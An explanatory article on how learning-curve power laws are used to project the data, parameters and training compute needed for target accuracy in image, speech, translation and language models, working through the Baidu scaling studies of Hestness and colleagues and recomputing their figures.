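# Projected training compute needed to reach target accuracy in image, speech and language models

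## What does it mean to project the compute needed for a target accuracy?

Projecting training compute means estimating, before training starts, how much arithmetic a neural network will need to reach a chosen error rate. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes examples, such as labeled photographs, transcribed recordings or passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each small batch to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Training compute is the total number of multiplications and additions this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), rather than a speed in FLOP per second.

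A full projection gives the number of training examples needed to reach the target, the number of parameters a network needs to make use of them, and the total FLOP. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) wrote the best-known projection to cover several domains, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, for hardware designers, who cannot easily guess what networks people will want to run on a future chip. They argued that new network designs are hard to predict, but the effects of more data and larger networks are not. Research planners can use the same numbers to estimate how long training will take before they start. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* that training a large network on a very large dataset can take months or years. Forecasters use projections to look further ahead. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson,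 Greenewald and colleagues (2020) extrapolated compute requirements to argue that progress along current lines would soon become economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

### The learning curve

Most projections start from a learning curve, which shows how error on unseen data changes with the amount of training data. Each point on it is a finished run on a different amount of data, unlike a training curve, which follows one run as it proceeds (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025, *LCDB 1.1*). Formally, a learning curve gives a learning method's expected error over random draws of a training set of size m. Experimenters approximate it by testing on examples kept out of training, ideally over several repeats.

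Over a wide range of sizes, many learning curves follow a power law:

ε(m) = α · m^(β_g)

Here ε is the error, m the number of training examples, and α a constant that depends on the task and the network design. The error exponent β_g is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the less each extra example helps. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log ε = log α + β_g · log m, the equation of a straight line with slope β_g. Researchers therefore plot learning curves with logarithmic scales on both axes, because a straight line is easy to extend. With an exponent of −0.3, every tenfold increase in data halves the error, whether from a thousand examples to ten thousand or from a million to ten million. Most theoretical work had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues measured values between about −0.07 and −0.35 in real applications.

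The power law describes only the middle of the curve. With very few examples, a network does no better than guessing. In a task with 1,000 image classes, a random guess is wrong 99.9% of the time, and the image networks in the 2017 Baidu experiments stayed near that level until they had roughly 25 images per class. In the power-law region that follows, each new example helps the network somewhat with unseen cases. Eventually the curve flattens towards the irreducible error, which no amount of data or compute removes. Some of this error comes from ambiguity in the task, such as a blurred photograph that fits two labels equally well, and some comes from mistakes in the labels.

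Nobody can read the irreducible error directly off the data. Hestness and colleagues reached it only in toy problems, not in any of their real applications, and suggested human error on the same task as a rough upper bound. The irreducible error has a more exact meaning for models that predict text or images piece by piece. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI interpret it as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model. They estimated it for small images and for video by fitting a power law plus a constant, but could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language, even with results from the largest language models of the time.

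The floor also affects the fit, because a power law plus a constant is a straight line on log-log axes only after that constant is subtracted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving the constant out can easily understate an exponent by a factor of more than two.

The formula is an empirical fit, known as a scaling law. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining what causes it. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed learning curves in general and concluded that no single model fits them all. Yan and colleagues found that about 14% of the curves in their database departed significantly from the expected shape, for instance because performance fell as data increased. Their database covers mostly classical methods applied to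 tabular data, so the 14% does not carry over to large image or language networks, but it is a reason to check that the results follow a straight line before extending it.

### From a target error to data, parameters and FLOP

To find the data that a target needs, one solves the power law for m. Dividing the result for the target by the result for the current system makes α cancel, which leaves the data multiplier:

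data multiplier = (current error / target error)^(1/|β_g|)

The projection is very sensitive to the fitted exponent, β_g. Suppose an image classifier has an error of 20% and its owner wants 10%, so the ratio of errors is 2. If β_g is −0.25, then 1/|β_g| is 4, and the target needs 2⁴ = 16 times the data. It would need 4 times the data if the exponent were −0.5, and 1,024 times if it were −0.1.

A network of fixed size eventually stops improving as it gets more data. In the Baidu speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The number of parameters therefore has to grow with the data, and it also follows a power law, p(m) = σ · m^(β_p), where σ is another fitted constant and β_p is the model-size exponent. Hestness and colleagues expect β_p to lie between 0.5 and 1. The upper limit is 1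 because, if parameters had to grow faster than the data, one could simply store the dataset instead of training a network. In the invented example, β_p = 0.5 means that 16 times the data requires 4 times the parameters.

Compute then follows by multiplication:

total FLOP = FLOP per parameter per example × parameters × examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The formula works because networks of any size use each parameter about the same number of times per example. Hestness and colleagues profiled real training runs and found that FLOP per example grew in proportion to parameters once networks had more than roughly 30 to 100 million of them. In the simplest case, the constant is 6 FLOP per parameter per word. The forward pass, which produces the output, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per word, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works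 out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP; *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses the same ratio. Henighan and colleagues accordingly approximate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a piece of an image.

The compute per parameter per example depends on what counts as an example. The 2019 Baidu paper gives 481 FLOP per parameter for its word-prediction network, far more than 6 FLOP per parameter per word. But its example is a whole sequence, and the Baidu group's word models processed sequences of up to 80 words, so 6 × 80 = 480 accounts for nearly all of it. Multiplying a per-sequence constant by a dataset size in words therefore overstates the compute by a factor of dozens. The image network needed 1,111 FLOP per parameter per image because it applies the same parameters at many positions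 in the picture.

With 1,000 FLOP per parameter per example and 100 epochs, the invented classifier comes out as follows.

| | Current system | Target system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 20% | 10% | ½ |
| Training examples | 1 million | 16 million | 16 |
| Parameters | 10 million | 40 million | 4 |
| Total training FLOP | 10¹⁸ | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |

If the number of epochs stays the same, the steps combine into one expression, in which the compute multiplier is the ratio of errors raised to the power (1 + β_p)/|β_g|. With β_p = 0.5, halving the error takes 8 times the compute at an error exponent of −0.5, and 32,768 times at −0.1. The assumption about epochs matters because developers usually train large language models for a single epoch but often train image classifiers for many. The 2019 Baidu paper projects running times for one epoch only.

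A floor of irreducible error changes the answer considerably. If 5 points of the classifier's 20% error are irreducible and the power law applies to the rest, reaching the target means cutting the reducible error from 15 points to 5. That is a factor of 3, which takes 3⁴ = 81 times the data instead of 16. If the floor is 10%, no amount of data reaches the target. Leaving the floor out of the fit causes two errors in opposite directions. The fitted slope is too shallow, which inflates the projected data, but the projection also ignores the limit on accuracy, which deflates it. Hestness and colleagues projected with a power law and no floor, although they had set their language targets close to published estimates of the entropy of English.

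### What "error" measures in each domain

For image classification, the usual measure is top-1 error, the share of images whose most likely label is wrong. Top-5 error is more lenient and counts an image as wrong only when the correct label is not among the five most likely. Speech researchers use the character or word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters or words divided by the length of the correct transcript. For translation, the Baidu group measured the share of wrongly predicted tokens, which is not the same as how good a reader would find the translation.

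Language models have no list of right answers in this sense, since many words can follow a given sentence. Researchers instead measure them by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The unit is the nat, or the bit if the logarithm is base 2. A cross-entropy of 3.0 nats means that the model typically gave the true word a probability of about 1 in 20.

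A fall of 10% means different things on these scales. If top-1 error falls from 20% to 18%, the classifier gets two more images right in every hundred. If cross-entropy falls from 3.0 to 2.7 nats, the typical probability the model gives the true word rises from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 15. If the text has an entropy of 2.5 nats, which is the lowest cross-entropy any model could reach, the language model has closed 60% of the gap to its floor, while the classifier has closed 10% if its floor is near zero. Small improvements near the floor can matter a good deal. Henighan and colleagues retrained networks that generated small images to classify images instead, and found that classification kept improving with network size after cross-entropy on the generation task had begun to level off.

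The projection depends on the error measure, even for a single task. For the same image networks, Hestness and colleagues found exponents of −0.31 for top-1 error and −0.49 for top-5 error, so cutting the error by a tenth would take about 40% more images for top-1 and about 24% more for top-5. They cautioned against comparing the exponent for cross-entropy directly with those for classification error. That caution applies to comparisons between image classification, usually scored by error, and language modelling, usually scored by cross-entropy.

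### The networks

Three kinds of network appear repeatedly in the projections. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so the same few parameters can detect an edge or texture anywhere in it. The convolutional network in the Baidu work is the ResNet, a very deep version with shortcuts between its layers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward. The best-known recurrent design is the LSTM. The Baidu projections for text, translation and speech all assume recurrent networks. A Transformer doesn't read step by step, but uses a mechanism called attention to let each position in the sequence draw directly on other positions.

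Transformers have since taken over much of the field. Henighan and colleagues trained essentially one Transformer design on images, video, text and mathematics problems, with only minor changes to its settings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as a Transformer-based model that may handle code and images as well as text. A projection for recurrent networks can therefore be correct for those networks but not apply to the models people later trained.

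### Two routes to a projection

One way to make the projection is to train one family of networks at many sizes on increasingly large slices of a dataset, keep the best result for each slice, and extend the line through those results. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the power law in data, parameters or compute appears only when the other two are not the bottleneck, so keeping only the best results is essential. The Baidu projections used this method. Keeping the design fixed largely isolates the effect of scale, but it also means the projection can't account for better designs that arrive later.

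The other route is to fit a line to published results. Thompson and colleagues went through 1,058 research papers, plotted each system's error against its compute on log-log axes and fitted a line. The line relates error directly to compute, without going through data or parameters. Because many papers report little about their compute, the group ran separate analyses with two measures, the operations in a single pass through the network and the "hardware burden", which is the number of processors times their speed times the training time. The line reflects the systems researchers built, including changes in design. But those systems came from teams with different budgets, and some may have used more compute than they needed, so the slope mixes the effect of compute with other differences between the systems.

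## How were the learning curves in each domain measured?

Baidu's 2017 study used one procedure to measure learning curves for language modelling, translation, image classification and speech recognition. Earlier researchers had usually plotted them for a single task, and often kept the network the same size as the amount of data grew.

### Earlier learning curves

In 1993, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had to decide whether to spend three weeks training a new handwritten-digit network on all 60,000 available examples. *Learning Curves*, by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, describes how they trained it on smaller sets and extrapolated from its error on both the training examples and unseen ones. As the training set grows, it becomes harder to fit every example, so training error rises while test error falls, and both approach the same floor. If they approach it at the same rate, half their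 sum equals the floor and their difference follows a pure power law. The group fitted the sum and the difference on the smaller sets and predicted that the new network, trained on all the examples, would have less than half the error of the old one. The full run agreed well with the prediction. The exponents they measured lay between −0.5 and −1, and were closer to −0.5 for harder tasks.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) of Microsoft trained four simple learning methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". The task needed no hand labeling, because well-edited text already contains the right word. Banko and Brill used up to 1 billion words of training data, a thousand times more than anyone had previously used for the task, and accuracy was still rising at that size. The methods also stored more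 information as the data grew. Hestness and colleagues later estimated from these results that the size of two of the methods grew with the data as a power law with an exponent of about 0.72.

In speech, *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which describes an earlier Baidu recogniser, gives word error rates for a network of 68 million parameters trained on 120 to 12,000 hours of audio. The error fell from 29.2% to 8.5%, and the Baidu team described the trend as a power law in which each tenfold increase in data cut the error by about 40%. Their figures depart slightly from a power law, since the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and the second by 39%. A network of fixed size would show this slowdown as it ran short of capacity, but an irreducible error would have a similar effect.

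For images, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, reported a different formula, in which the score rose with the logarithm of the number of training images. They trained a 101-layer ResNet on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million web images, then trained it further to find objects in photographs. Their result hardly contradicts a power law, because the two formulas are almost impossible to tell apart over a thirtyfold range when the error changes little. If an error falls from 70% to 63% over that range, a power law and a logarithmic line through the same endpoints never differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The score also measured object detection after the second round of training, rather than error on the original task. Sun and colleagues added that they had based their training settings on experience with about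 1 million images, so their results probably understate the value of more data.

### The Baidu procedure

The 2017 study followed the same steps in each domain:

1. Choose a network design that ranks among the best on a large dataset. "Large" means that a hundredth or a thousandth of the data would still be enough for useful experiments.
2. Shuffle the dataset, so that any slice has a similar mix of examples, and cut it into slices called shards. Each shard is about twice the size of the previous one, for example 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data. Set aside one validation set that overlaps with none of them and use it to score every network.
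3. Remove regularisation, the techniques that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The size of the network then largely determines how much it can fit.
4. On the smallest shard, train many versions of the network with different numbers of layers and units, and keep the one with the lowest validation error.
5. For the next shard, enlarge the winning network, at most in proportion to the data, and train a set of candidates around that size. In most cases, also vary the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into an update). Keep the best network and repeat.
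6. Plot the winners' errors against shard size on log-log axes and fit a line, whose slope is β_g. The winners' parameter counts give β_p in the same way.

The team scored each network by its average error per output (word, character or image) and thought this choice mattered for getting predictable curves. They sometimes trained on one measure and reported another, as with the translation networks, which were trained to minimise cross-entropy.

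They made some exceptions to step 3. The translation networks kept dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off part of the network during training. Runs without it gave similar exponents. The image networks trained on randomly flipped and recoloured copies of the photographs, which also discourages memorisation.

The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs lasted six weeks. In every domain, the curves end at the dataset size where training reached compute limits, most often because the network no longer fitted in the GPU's memory.

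The search in steps 4 and 5 also affects how strong the straight lines are as evidence. The best network found on a shard gives only an upper limit on the lowest error the design could reach there, so a limited search leaves the point too high. At 10% of the text dataset for word models, and 2% for character models, the errors began to drift above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings, and larger batch sizes and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This was sensible, and the lower errors are real, but the team searched hardest where a point missed the line, so the lines look somewhat straighter than they would after an even search. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) calls the power laws strikingly consistent, but notes that the study gives no computationally efficient way to find the network configuration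 that attains them.

### The exponents and how firm they are

The table gives the main results. Its fifth column converts each exponent into the share of error that ten times more data removes if the network also grows. Error means cross-entropy in the language-model rows and error rate in the others.

| Domain | Network | Training data | β_g | Error removed by 10× data | β_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
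| Language, words | LSTM | 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word set | −0.0656 | 14% | 0.69 |
| Language, characters | Recurrent highway network | 0.01% to 4% of the Billion Word set | −0.094 to −0.095 | about 20% | 0.78 or 0.92 |
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Up to 130 million tokens, German to English | −0.128 | 26% | 0.68 (published 2019) |
| Images, top-1 | ResNet | 1 to 800 ImageNet images per class | −0.309 | 51% | 0.573 |
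| Images, top-5 | ResNet | Same | −0.488 | 67% | Same |
| Speech, characters | Deep Speech 2 and an attention model | Up to 11,940 hours | −0.299 | 50% | 0.54 (published 2019) |

The word-model results are the best supported. They cover a 400-fold range of data sizes and several model designs, trained on the Billion Word dataset, a public collection of English text, with the vocabulary limited to the 10,000 most common words. The team estimated the error exponent to within 1% and the two-layer LSTM's model-size exponent to within 5%. The model-size exponent was 0.69 for the two-layer LSTM and 0.78 for a four-layer LSTM, so with ten times the data, the two-layer network needs about 5 times the parameters and the four-layer network about 6 times.

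The character models predict one letter or symbol at a time from a set of 98. They use a recurrent highway network, which processes each character through several layers before moving to the next. The error exponent barely depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. It was −0.0936 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and −0.0954 with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The model-size exponent varied much more, from 0.78 with SGD to 0.92 with Adam. With 100 times the data, these exponents correspond to networks about 36 and 69 times larger, respectively. This uncertainty carries over to any compute projection for character models.

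For translation, the team trained on 4.5 million German sentences and their English versions. They tested only one model design and estimated that the learning curve, if extended, would have an exponent of about −0.128. The 2017 paper gives no model-size exponent for translation. The 0.68 figure comes from the 2019 follow-up, in which Hestness and colleagues credit it to the earlier experiments.

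The image experiments used ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks with 10 to 200 layers and between 89,000 and 121 million parameters. The shards ranged from 1 to 800 images per class, but the straight part of the curve starts at about 25, where the networks begin to do better than guessing. It therefore covers a 32-fold range, much less than for the word models. The team varied both the depth of the networks and the number of filters in each layer, so the model-size exponent of 0.573 comes from a fine-grained search. Even on the smallest shards, the best networks needed at least 3.4 million parameters.

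The speech networks learned from 8 million recorded utterances, and the team measured character error rate without the separate language model that a working recogniser would use to correct its guesses. The error exponent of −0.299 has a margin of 0.7%. The evidence for the model-size exponent is much weaker. The team tried only a coarse set of network sizes, considered the results less meaningful than those for language and images, and published no exponent in 2017. The 2019 paper gave the model-size exponent as 0.54 and credited it to the original experiments. That paper also gives slightly different values for some error exponents, with −0.291 for speech and −0.092 for characters, but these changes matter much less than the doubt about the model-size exponent.

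### Networks of fixed size and networks that grow

The translation experiments included a second kind of curve. Theory predicted that a network of fixed size would follow a power law with an exponent of −0.5 and then flatten once it ran out of capacity:

ε(m) = α · m^(β_g) + γ

γ is the error that remains when extra data no longer improves this particular network. It differs from the irreducible error of the task because a larger network would have a lower γ. Hestness and colleagues trained two networks, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard. They repeated runs with different random starting points and used the median result. The formula fitted both curves with a typical deviation of less than 0.6%, but the exponents were −0.36 for the smaller network and −0.30 for the larger one, both closer to zero than −0.5.

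The team then drew a composite curve, with an exponent of −0.128, through the best network at each data size. The fixed networks had steeper exponents, but these describe only the part of the error above γ. For example, if a fixed network has γ = 30%, an exponent of −0.30 and a starting error of 60%, ten times the data brings the error to 45%, a hundred times to 37.5% and a thousand times to about 34%. Each tenfold increase removes a smaller share of the total error: 25%, then 17%, then 10%. A composite curve with an exponent of −0.128 removes about 26% every time, because the network grows with the data.

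The fixed-size speech networks behaved the same way, although the largest, with 87 million parameters, stayed close to the composite line up to larger datasets than the smaller ones did. The composite exponent is the right one for projections as long as the developer intends to enlarge the network along with the data. Putting −0.30 into the data-multiplier formula without γ would greatly underestimate what it takes to reach the translation target.

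### Do better designs change the slope?

Hestness and colleagues also claimed that, within a domain, a better network design or optimiser lowers the whole learning curve by a constant factor without changing its slope, so the curves of rival designs would be parallel on log-log axes. In word modelling, the exponent was −0.066 for the LSTM and −0.070 for the recurrent highway network, although the two process text differently. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones but gained proportionally as much from extra data. In speech, Deep Speech 2 had an exponent of −0.299 and the attention model −0.296. In character modelling, Adam lowered the curve by about 5% and hardly changed its slope.

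If the claim holds, a better design reduces error as much as a fixed multiple of the training data would. At an exponent of −0.0954, lowering the error by 5% is equivalent to using about 1.7 times the training data. This does not mean Adam needs less compute, because the character models trained with it needed roughly 8 to 11 times as many parameters as those trained with SGD.

Parallel curves would also let researchers compare designs on small datasets and train only the best one at full scale. Cortes and colleagues had warned against this shortcut because learning curves can cross. A classifier that leads at 10,000 examples may fall behind by 15,000. Both positions can hold if curves cross mainly when one classifier runs out of capacity, since the Baidu team let every design grow. Still, the small dataset has to be large enough to take the networks past the guessing stage. The Baidu team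 found that badly initialised or badly tuned networks could stay at that stage even with plenty of data, and they left how to choose a safe size to later work.

The paper's conclusion applies the slope claim to every domain tested, but the team compared designs only in language modelling and speech, and all of those designs were recurrent. Translation and image classification each had a single design. The gap between −0.066 and −0.070 is also larger than the 1% margin on the word-model exponent, and it affects projections somewhat, since cutting the cross-entropy by a tenth takes 4.9 times the data at −0.066 and 4.5 times at −0.070. The team had found nothing that changed an exponent but did not rule it out, and they suggested testing methods that alter the data, such as filtering or augmentation. The possible gain from a better exponent was largest for language. At the theoretical exponent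 of −0.5, ten times the data would remove 68% of a word model's cross-entropy instead of 14%, at least until the model came near the entropy of the text.

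## How much data, model size and compute did each domain need?

Hestness and colleagues presented their projection in February 2019 at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. For each domain, they started from the error of the best system of the time, chose a much lower target, and used the exponents from the 2017 experiments to calculate how much the data and the network would have to grow. They then estimated how much arithmetic such large networks would need and how long an accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, would take to do it.

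### The multipliers

| Domain | Starting error | Target | Starting dataset | Data multiplier | Model multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 nats | 768 million words | 100 | 23 | 2,300 |
| Language, characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 bits | 3.48 billion characters | 971 | 456 | 440,000 |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | 130 million word pieces | 750 | 90 | 68,000 |
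| Speech | 9.5% CER | 4% | 425 million characters | 33 | 6.6 | 220 |
| Images | 19.4% top-1 | 5% | 1.3 million images | 81 | 12 | 1,000 |

Hestness and colleagues published the data and model multipliers. The compute multiplier is the product of the two, which gives the growth in compute per epoch if the FLOP per parameter per example stays the same. The printed errors and exponents don't quite reproduce the data multipliers for speech and characters, but the model multipliers all follow from the data multipliers.

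The word model and the image classifier need similar growth in data. The classifier has to reduce its error by 74% and the word model has to reduce its cross-entropy by only 26%, but the word model's learning curve is much flatter. Speech needs the least compute growth of the five. Image classification needs over four times as much because its target is further from its starting point.

The amounts of data were large but not unreasonable for the time. Hestness and colleagues noted that Google researchers had already trained image classifiers on 300 times as many images as earlier datasets held, and had said they wanted to train a language model on a trillion words. The word-model target needs 77 billion words, less than a tenth of that. The character-model target needs 3.4 trillion characters, or roughly 600 billion words. Text is also compact and needs no labels. A hundred times the word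 dataset would take up about 390 gigabytes, compared with about 55 terabytes for 33 times the speech dataset. If the speech figures refer to the same 11,940 hours of recordings as the 2017 experiments, the speech target needs about 45 years of transcribed audio.

### Where the targets came from

Hestness and colleagues based their targets on deep-learning experts' opinions and published estimates of irreducible error. They cited a study for every target except the 12% for translation, which therefore appears to rest on expert opinion alone. The cited studies don't support the other four targets equally well.

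Both language targets go back to Claude Shannon, who measured how predictable English is in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar text one letter at a time, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times. He also tested how much context helps, using samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the person knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

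These counts contain the same information as the text, because an identical guesser could rebuild the passage from the counts alone. Most of the counts are ones, so their entropy is low and easy to estimate, and it sets an upper limit on the entropy of the text. Shannon also derived a lower limit from them. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives the limits as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character and estimates from simulations that the true value is 1.1 bits or less. Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996) notes that Cover and King reached an upper limit of 1.25 bits in 1978, using a gambling method on the same text.

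The character model starts at Shannon's upper limit, 1.30 bits, and has to reach 0.70 bits, within 0.1 bits of his lower limit. Shannon's own estimate was around 1 bit per letter. If he was right, and the estimate carries over to the Billion Word dataset, no amount of data would bring a character model to 0.70 bits. The estimate may not carry over exactly, because Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, while the Baidu models predicted 98 symbols. He also found newspaper writing somewhat harder to guess than literary prose. The Billion Word text comes largely from news, so its entropy could well be higher than that of a biography.

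The word target is about as ambitious as the character target. It is a cross-entropy of 2.48 nats, or 3.58 bits per word. Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, so the target is about 0.65 bits per character. By the same rough conversion, the word model starts at 0.88 bits per character, far ahead of the character model, perhaps partly because a limited vocabulary makes words easier to predict. The character model has to improve more to reach a similar point, which accounts for some of its much larger multiplier.

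For speech, Hestness and colleagues cited *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which reported a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded conversations. Professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% in Microsoft's own test, and 5.1% in an IBM study that gave them more listening passes and the context of each remark. The human error rate also depends on the recordings. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 5.9% for transcribers on Switchboard, where strangers discussed a set topic, but 11.3% on open-ended conversations between friends and family.

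These are all word error rates, but the Baidu target is a character error rate of 4%. One wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so a transcript's character error rate is normally lower than its word error rate. If a typical wrong word has half its letters wrong, a 4% character error rate corresponds to a word error rate of about 8%, which is worse than the transcribers achieved on Switchboard. The comparison is loose because the Baidu group used different recordings and no separate language model, while the Microsoft system used several language models. Still, the cited study doesn't show that a 4% character error rate is beyond human level.

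For images, the mismatch is in the opposite direction, because the Baidu group's 5% target and starting point are top-1 errors, while the human figure of about 5% is a top-5 error from one person. The group cites *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), in which two trained annotators labeled test images by choosing up to five of the 1,000 classes for each one. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 with a 5.1% error rate. The other practised on only 100, then labeled 258 with a 12.0% error rate. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had a 6.8% error rate on the same 1,500 images.

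Networks had beaten the human figure for top-5 error well before 2019. The network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reached 4.94%, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning entries at 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. If Hestness and colleagues had meant a top-5 error of 5%, their projection would have needed no growth. A top-1 error of 5% is much stricter than anything the human study measured. With 81 times the data and the top-5 exponent of −0.488, top-5 error would fall by a factor of about 8.5, from 3.57% to roughly 0.4%. The annotators found that about 0.3% of the test images had wrong labels, so the target, expressed as a top-5 error, is very close to the lowest error that label mistakes allow.

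The projections depend heavily on the target. With a top-1 error target of 10% instead of 5%, the image classifier would need 8.5 times the data instead of 81 times, and about 29 times the compute instead of 1,000 times.

### The image row from start to finish

The calculation for images follows the steps set out earlier, with real numbers.

The starting error is 3.88 times the target (19.4 / 5). Error scales with dataset size to the power β_g = −0.309, so reaching the target takes about 3.88^(1/0.309) ≈ 80.5 times as much data. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the projected requirement is about 103 million.

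**Parameters.** Model size grows as the 0.57 power of dataset size, so 80.5 times the data requires 80.5^0.57, or about 12.2, times the parameters. The fitted curve gives about 60 million parameters for ImageNet at its current size, so the target accuracy requires about 732 million.

The ResNet needs 1,111 FLOP per parameter per image, or about 0.8 trillion FLOP per image. Hestness and colleagues assumed that an accelerator would process 32 images in each training step, which comes to 26 trillion FLOP by this simple formula. Their table lists 28 trillion, presumably because they used a more detailed model of the network for the final figures.

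The figures for compute per parameter come from profiling 100 to 500 randomly chosen steps of real training runs. They include only the arithmetic that the network's mathematics requires, not the extra instructions a chip executes to find its data. They range from 149 FLOP per parameter per example for translation to 1,111 for images.

For the text models, almost all the variation comes from the length of an example. Take a word model with l LSTM layers of h units each, a vocabulary of v words and sequences of q words. Its parameters and the FLOP in its forward pass are approximately:

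parameters ≈ 8h²l + 2hv

forward FLOP ≈ q · (16h²l + 2hv)

The 2hv in the first formula counts the parameters in two tables of equal size. One turns each input word into a list of numbers, which needs no arithmetic because the program only looks up a row. The other produces a score for every possible next word and takes 2 FLOP per parameter. As the network gets wider, the h² terms dominate and the ratio of FLOP to parameters approaches 2q, or 6q with the backward pass included.

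The value of 6q is 480 for the word model's 80-word sequences, as worked out earlier, and 900 for the character model's 150-character sequences, which matches the profiled value exactly. The 149 for translation corresponds to about 25 word pieces, the average length of the English test sentences, so the figure is low because the Baidu group counted one fairly short sentence as an example. Per word or character, the figures for the text models are about the same. The 775 for speech is harder to check this way because the network reads about 300 time steps but shortens the sequence between layers.

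**Time per step.** Hestness and colleagues estimated running times with the roofline model, a standard way to find the best speed a program could reach on a given chip. A chip has to do the arithmetic and also move numbers to and from its memory. Even if it does both at once, the step lasts at least as long as the slower of the two:

step time = the larger of (FLOP per step / usable FLOP per second) and (bytes moved per step / usable bytes per second)

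The accelerator in the estimate resembled NVIDIA's V100, with a peak of 15.67 trillion FLOP per second and a memory bandwidth of 898 gigabytes per second. Hestness and colleagues assumed that programs could use 80% of the peak speed and 70% of the bandwidth, or about 12.5 trillion FLOP and 0.63 trillion bytes per second. At these rates, arithmetic limits the chip's speed only if a program does more than 19.9 FLOP per byte moved.

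A training step on 32 images moves about 0.4 trillion bytes, which takes 0.6 seconds. Its 28 trillion FLOP take about 2.2 seconds, so arithmetic limits the speed. The published step time is 2.3 seconds.

The number of examples per step, or batch size, affects this balance. In each step, the chip loads the parameters and writes back their new values however many examples it processes, so a larger batch spreads that traffic over more examples but takes up more memory. Hestness and colleagues chose the smallest batch that minimized the time per example, which was 32 for images and between 96 and 128 in the other domains.

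One epoch of 103 million images in batches of 32 takes about 3.2 million steps. At a little over 2.2 seconds per step, that is 84 days on one accelerator. With about 100 accelerators in parallel, an epoch would take less than a day. Hestness and colleagues considered this feasible because researchers were already training on that scale.

### Total compute in each domain

Hestness and colleagues gave running times but no totals in FLOP. The totals in the last column of the table are calculated from their figures by dividing the length of an epoch by the time per step, then multiplying the resulting number of steps by the FLOP per step. For images, an 84-day epoch at 2.3 seconds per step is about 3.2 million steps, and at 28 trillion FLOP per step the total is about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

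| Domain | Data at the target | Parameters | FLOP per parameter per example | One epoch on one accelerator | Total FLOP for one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, words | 77 billion words | 23.8 billion | 481 | 31,000 days (85 years) | 3 × 10²² |
| Language, characters | 3.4 trillion characters | 146 billion | 900 | 3.5 million days (9,600 years) | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Translation | 97.4 billion word pieces | 18.9 billion | 149 | 16,000 days (44 years) | 2 × 10²² |
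| Speech | 14 billion characters | 727 million | 775 | 93 days | 10²⁰ |
| Images | 103 million images | 732 million | 1,111 | 84 days | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

In all five rows, arithmetic takes longer than moving data, so each total also equals the epoch's duration multiplied by 12.5 trillion FLOP per second. This provides a check on the division by step time.

The word row is inconsistent with the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For 23.8 billion parameters and 77 billion words, the rule gives 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the figure in the table. The number of steps in the published epoch time implies about 26 words per sequence, roughly the length of a sentence, but the compute per sequence, 481 FLOP per parameter, is what the rule gives for 80 words. In the 2017 experiments, the team joined sentences end to end so that each sequence held 80 real words. If the target network worked the same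 way, an epoch would take about 27 years instead of 85.

The translation row is also inconsistent: its published FLOP per step is about 275 FLOP per parameter per example instead of 149. At 149, the total would be about 9 × 10²¹. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking much, because even the lower figures for words and translation are about a hundred times those for images and speech, and the character model is another two orders of magnitude higher.

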